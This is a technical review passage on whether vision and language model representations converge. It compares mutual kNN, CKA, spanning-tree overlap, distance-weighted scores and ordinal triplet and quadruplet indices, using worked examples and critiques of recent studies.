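Gröger and colleagues found that neighbour overlap still rises with capability after calibration, and Koepke and colleagues do not dispute those measurements. Both groups find clear agreement when k is about 1% of the gallery. Gröger and colleagues call this agreement local because they compare it with CKA, which uses all pairs, while Koepke and colleagues call it coarse because a large gallery contains many closer neighbours. The results of Koepke and colleagues do limit the Aristotelian hypothesis, because the agreement hardly extends to the ten nearest of a million items.

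Other disagreements are factual, and further experiments could settle them. One is whether overlap keeps rising among the strongest language models when the captions are good. Another is whether better models share finer detail. Measuring the exponent of Shi and colleagues for models of increasing capability would test this directly. If the exponent moved from −0.57 towards the −0.21 of two vision models, the private part of each representation would be shrinking.

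The rest of the dispute is about what convergence means. Koepke and colleagues argue that full convergence would require agreement on fine detail. They compare models to animals as the biologist Jakob von Uexküll saw them, with each species living in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. Huh and colleagues' weaker version of the hypothesis predicts agreement only on the information that the inputs share. Low overlap among millions of items is compatible with this version, because the closest neighbours may depend on details that captions omit. But testing it requires an independent estimate of how much information is shared, since its defenders could otherwise attribute any low score to missing information.

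Coarse agreement can still be useful. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), co-written by Phillip Isola, who also co-wrote the original hypothesis, aligns image and text encoders without any matched pairs, using only how each encoder arranges its items. Balestriero and LeCun report that in its best result on a set of 40,504 images and captions, an average of 2% of the candidates, or about 800, were closer than the correct match. Alignment at that level is good enough to recognise many kinds of object but not to find the caption of a particular photograph.

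*Reality and Practice* accepts that representations are converging but objects to the Platonic interpretation. Kernels describe only how items relate to one another, and the kernel that Huh and colleagues derive summarises which observations occur together in the data. On this view, even perfect agreement at every gallery size would show only that two models had learned the same relations from their data. The claim that they had recovered a reality behind the data would need a separate argument.

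## Agreement on order and agreement on distance, 2026

After calibration, mutual kNN still rises with model capability, but CKA mostly doesn't. The Aristotelian hypothesis attributes this contrast to mutual kNN measuring local agreement and CKA measuring global agreement. But mutual kNN also uses only the order of distances, while CKA depends on their sizes, so models might agree on the overall order and differ only in the sizes.

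You and colleagues separated the two possibilities in September 2026 with a score for each combination.

| | Which items are related | How far apart they are as well |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Mutual kNN | Distance-weighted mutual kNN |
| Global | Spanning-tree overlap | Distance-weighted spanning-tree overlap |

Part of this table was already known. Gröger and colleagues had found that image and text models agree on local neighbours but not on local distances. But nobody had tested a global score that ignores distances.

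### A tree that links every item

One way to build a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all n items, is to go through the pairs from the closest to the farthest, linking each pair unless earlier links already connect the two items, directly or through others. For the six items, the links and their lengths are:

| Link | In A | In B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R–S (3) | R–S (1) |
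| 2 | S–T (4) | P–U (3) |
| 3 | P–Q (7) | R–T (3) |
| 4 | Q–R (9) | Q–U (4) |
| 5 | T–U (10) | Q–T (6) |

In A, R and T are only 7 apart but get no link of their own, because both already connect to S.

Spanning-tree overlap is the share of links that two trees have in common. Here only R–S occurs in both, so the overlap is 1/5, or 0.20. Each tree contains n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a link in one tree is also in an unrelated tree with probability 2/n. For six items this probability is 0.33, so the fold's overlap is below chance. For 1,024 items it is 0.002.

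You and colleagues call the score H₀ skeleton overlap, after a topological method that tracks how separate groups merge as a distance threshold rises, with each merger adding one link to the tree. The score is older than this name. *Asset trees and asset graphs in financial markets* used the share of common links to track how relations between stocks change over time, and *The Evolution of Interdependence in World Equity Markets* gives the same formula. In the first paper, a network that did not have to connect every stock kept more of its links from one step to the next than the tree did.

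The tree is arguably global because it has to connect every item. If the data form two distant clusters, every item's k nearest neighbours may lie in its own cluster, and linking neighbours then leaves the clusters unconnected. But a spanning tree must include a link between them. Whether a pair gets a link also depends on which other items are already connected, so one can't work out the tree from each item's neighbours separately.

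### How much of the tree is local

You and colleagues applied both identity scores to the 204 pairs of vision and language models from the calibration study, using the same 1,024 images and captions, layer search and calibration. All 204 pairs scored above chance on both. Like mutual kNN, spanning-tree overlap generally rose with the size of the language model and of the vision model. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.968. The researchers concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods to global structure.

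A correlation that high could also mean that the two scores measure nearly the same thing. Shi and colleagues replied in October that every spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. The procedure that builds the tree always adds this link, because the item is not yet connected to any other when the procedure reaches its shortest link. These links make up at least half of any tree, and they made up about 85% in the models that Shi and colleagues examined.

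Shi and colleagues then measured spanning-tree overlap for 136 pairs of vision and language models. About 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links, and the overlap was typically only 1.2 to 1.3 times the mutual kNN score at k = 1. The remaining links, which they call bridges, join the small groups that nearest-neighbour links leave separate. Only the bridges can provide evidence of agreement beyond nearest neighbours. Bridge overlap exceeded chance in 93% of model pairs at the middle layers and in all pairs at the last layer, but its rise with model size in the BLOOMZ family was not significant (p = 0.23).

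Bridges make up about 15% of each tree but about 12% of the shared links, so models agree on them roughly three quarters as often as on nearest-neighbour links. This gives some support to You and colleagues. Agreement between models does extend past the nearest neighbour, but nobody has shown that agreement beyond that point grows with capability.

Most bridges are probably short as well, since each is the shortest available link between two groups. You and colleagues acknowledge that single links need not span long distances. Large rearrangements therefore hardly change the score. The two networks described earlier both sort photographs into tight groups of dogs, wolves and trucks, but one puts the dogs beside the wolves and the other puts them beside the trucks. With 100 photographs in each group, the tree has 299 links, and 297 of them lie inside the groups. If the groups have the same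 internal arrangement in both networks, spanning-tree overlap is at least 0.99, even though the networks position the groups differently, which is the only difference a global score was needed to detect.

### Penalising differences in distance

To bring distances in, You and colleagues kept the shared neighbours and shared links as they were and gave each a weight. They first divided all distances in a representation by its 90th percentile, so that the overall scale doesn't matter. If a shared pair is then a apart in one representation and b apart in the other, its weight is

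w = exp(−|log a − log b| / τ).

The weight of each shared pair is its shorter distance divided by its longer one, raised to the power 1/τ. When τ is very large, every shared pair counts fully and the score is ordinary mutual kNN or spanning-tree overlap. A small τ leaves weight only for pairs whose two distances are almost equal.

| Longer distance exceeds shorter by | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
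|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.39 | below 0.0001 |
| 20% | 0.83 | 0.16 | below 0.0001 |

After this scaling, the one shared link among the six items, R–S, is 0.12 long in A and 0.07 long in B. Spanning-tree overlap falls from 0.20 to 0.11 at τ = 1 and to 0.0005 at τ = 0.1.

The next table shows how much of the unweighted score the 204 model pairs kept on average. The last column gives a simple calculation for comparison.

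| τ | Mutual kNN | Spanning-tree overlap | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 37.0% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.06% |

The local and global scores fall almost in parallel down to τ = 0.01. You et al. take this as a sign that the main divide is between identity and distance, not between local and global.

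The size of the fall, though, follows almost entirely from the formula. For the last column, if the mismatch |log a − log b| is exponentially distributed across pairs with mean 0.17, the average weight is 1/(1 + 0.17/τ). A mean of 0.17 closely fits both columns until τ becomes extremely small. In general, if mismatches vary smoothly across pairs, once τ is well below the typical mismatch, every tenfold cut in τ reduces the score about tenfold, whatever the models have learned.

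So a fall to 6% does not show that almost all agreement is lost. A mean of 0.17 implies that the two distances differ by less than about 12% for half of the shared pairs. It is hard to judge whether that is close agreement without a comparison, such as the mismatch between two vision models or two training runs of one model. The agreement may be unimpressive, because wide representations tend to place all items at similar distances.

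For the same reason, finding the fall in other settings is not very informative. You et al. found it with cosine similarities in place of distances, with distances measured along an estimated curved surface, and with 143 pairs of video and language models, where 81%, 29% and 4% of mutual kNN remained at the first three values of τ.

### The trend with capability

You et al. recognise that the scores have to fall, and they put more weight on the rank correlation between model size and alignment within each family of models. These correlations would not change if a smaller τ merely multiplied all scores by the same factor.

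| | No weights | τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model size, local | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Language-model size, global | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| Vision-model size, local | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Vision-model size, global | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.17 |

All four correlations drop, which the formula alone does not require. The weighted score is the unweighted one multiplied by the average weight of the shared pairs. For the trend to weaken, the average weight must therefore vary between models in a way that works against it. Larger language models share more neighbours with vision models, but the distances to those neighbours seem to match less well. (The search over layers complicates this a little, since the best pair of layers can change with τ.)

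At the strict end, noise probably explains much of the drop. A mutual kNN of 0.15 on 1,024 items means about 1,500 shared neighbours. At τ = 0.1 their weights add up to about 600, which is plenty. At τ = 0.0001 they add up to about 1.2, so the score depends on a few pairs with nearly identical distances and is too noisy to follow model size closely, even if the underlying trend is unchanged. You et al. tested the drop by shuffling the size labels within families and found it significant in all four rows, but it could also be significant if noise were hiding a real trend.

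At τ = 0.1, where the evidence is more reliable, the flattening appears mainly in language models. The correlation with language-model size falls by half or more, while the correlation with vision-model size is almost as high as it is without weights.

Noise may also explain the one difference between local and global scores that You and colleagues report. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of model pairs were still above chance on the local score but only 40.2% on the global one. A tree of 1,024 items has 1,023 links, whereas the neighbour lists have 10,240 entries, so the global score runs out of matching pairs much sooner.

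### Same order, different distances?

Shi and colleagues proved that two networks that learn the same relation with different training objectives can agree on the order of all distances but not on the distances themselves. In their idealised setting, both networks learn from pairs of related inputs. If one objective gives a squared distance D between two items, the other gives a squared distance of 2(1 − exp(−D/2t)), where t is a constant. This value always rises with D, so closer pairs stay closer, but long distances are compressed. The networks would therefore have identical neighbour lists and spanning trees, but their CKA would stay below 1 however much data they had.

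In a simulation of this setting, 94 of 96 pairs of networks put all the distances among eight test items in the same order after about 17 billion examples. Their distances still differed, however, after being scaled to the same average. No pair agreed on the order after 270 million examples or fewer, so exact agreement on order takes a great deal of data even in a favourable case.

Real vision and language models differ in which pairs of items are closer together, not only in the scale of their distances. Shi and colleagues converted the squared distances in one model into those in the other, first with the best-fitting straight line and then with the best-fitting increasing curve. If the models shared an order and differed only in scale, the curve would remove most of the mismatch that the line left. In the typical pair of models, it removed about 0.1% of the mismatch or less.

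### Counting comparisons

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares and colleagues, 2026) proposed the triplet similarity index, which measures agreement on order directly. Each comparison takes an item i and two others, j and k, and checks whether both representations agree on which of the two is nearer to i. The index is the share of all comparisons on which they agree.

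With six items, each item has ten pairs of others to compare, which makes 60 comparisons.

| From | P | Q | R | S | T | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements out of 10 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

The total is 36, so the index is 36/60, or 0.6. The items near the fold keep almost all of their ordering, but U loses most of its ordering.

If B is unrelated to A, then j is as likely to be nearer than k in B as farther, whatever their order in A. The chance level is therefore one half, as long as ties are rare. Unlike the chance levels of CKA and mutual kNN, it doesn't depend on the number of items, the width or the shape of the data. In tests with random data, the index stayed near 0.5 as the number of items and the width varied. However, one half is only the average. Scores for particular shuffled pairings vary around it, and with six items, a score of 0.6 is no evidence of agreement.

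If there are no ties, the index equals 1 if and only if mutual kNN equals 1 at every k from 1 to n − 2. This is because an item's k-th nearest neighbour is the one that appears among its nearest k but not among its nearest k − 1, so if all of these sets are the same in both representations, the whole ranking is too. When the index is below 1, the mutual kNN scores give only an upper bound on it, which is their average over all k, weighted in proportion to k. For the six items, the scores for k = 1 to 4 are 0.33, 0.58, 0.61 and 0.83, with weights of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The bound is 0.67, and the actual index is 0.60.

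A companion score, the quadruplet similarity index, compares distances between separate pairs, such as whether P is closer to Q than R is to S. It can detect changes of scale that leave every item's ranking of the others unchanged. For example, suppose four items lie on a line at 0, 1, 100 and 102, and the last one moves to 100.5. Each item still ranks the other three in the same order, so the triplet index is 1. But the last two items used to be farther apart than the first two and are now closer together, and the quadruplet index drops to 1/3. For the six items it is 30/45, or 0.67. The index counts a tie in only one representation as a disagreement, which accounts for six of the 15 disagreements.

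### Outliers and sampling

Each comparison counts equally, however large the distances, so a few extreme items can't dominate the result as they can with CKA. Moving 20 of 1,000 items any distance can change the triplet index by at most 0.06, because about 94% of the comparisons involve none of them. Adding the outlier V to the six items raises the triplet index only from 0.60 to 0.69.

Soares and colleagues compared a set of representations with a copy in which they had moved 2% of the items. When the items moved far enough, CKA, CKNNA and mutual kNN fell almost to zero, while the ordinal scores barely changed. The mutual kNN result is surprising, since moving a few items should disturb only a few neighbour lists. It fell because the researchers used raw inner products to find neighbours, and an item with a very long vector has a large inner product with many others, so it enters their lists.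 When they used Euclidean distance instead, mutual kNN stayed close to 1. Scaling all vectors to length 1, as Huh and colleagues did, should also prevent the problem, so this test is not a strong argument against mutual kNN as most of the literature uses it.

The larger practical advantage is that the index takes less computation, because it can be estimated from a random sample of triplets instead of all of them. An estimate within ε of the exact index with probability 1 − δ takes ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) triplets. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% probability, that is about 18,400, whether the dataset has a thousand items or a billion. Mutual kNN has no such shortcut. Averaging it over batches of 1,000 items left an error that did not shrink with more batches, presumably because each batch is a small gallery in which ten neighbours make up a larger share of the items.

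The guarantee applies only to the items measured. For the larger population they represent, the corresponding guarantee with 1,024 items is only that the index is within about 0.07 of its population value. The true error is probably smaller, but an error that large would matter for scores not far above one half.

Soares and colleagues also applied the index to three sizes of CLIP, comparing ImageNet photographs with the text of their labels. Both ordinal scores rose with CLIP's accuracy, while CKA fell from the medium to the large model. They attribute the fall to the large model's greater width. This explanation is doubtful because greater width raises ordinary CKA, and here they used an estimator that removes this bias.

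### Close neighbours in an average over all scales

The upper bound gives mutual kNN much more weight at large k than at small k. With 1,024 items, values of k from 1 to 10 have a combined weight of about 0.01%, while values above half the dataset size have about 75%. The index is formally an average over all scales, but the closest neighbours hardly affect it.

Two artificial cases show how misleading this can be. Each has a thousand items in ten tight, well-separated clusters of 100, and the two representations agree on which items belong to each cluster. In the first case, they also agree on how the clusters are arranged, but the order of items within each cluster is random. In the second, they rank each item's neighbours within its cluster identically, but their rankings of items outside the cluster are unrelated.

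| | Mutual kNN, k = 10 | Triplet index |
|---|---|---|
| Same layout of clusters, random order inside them | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Same order inside clusters, unrelated layout | 1.00 | 0.59 |

In the first case, complete disagreement about each item's 99 closest neighbours lowers the index by only 0.005. The rest of the loss comes from comparisons between two members of some other cluster. An index of 0.95 means that 95% of comparisons agree, but most of those comparisons are between items that are both far away.

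This makes the triplet index poorly suited to testing whether vision and language models agree on the closest of a million items, the question that the large galleries raised. The index would remain steady as the gallery grew, even as agreement on the ten nearest neighbours disappeared. It is better suited to measuring the broad arrangement that spanning trees miss. With the 300 photographs of dogs, wolves and trucks, 22% of each dog's comparisons are between a wolf and a truck, and all of these reverse when the dogs move from one group to the other. Keeping only comparisons that involve an item's near neighbours would make the index local, but finding those neighbours requires searching the whole dataset, which random sampling avoids.
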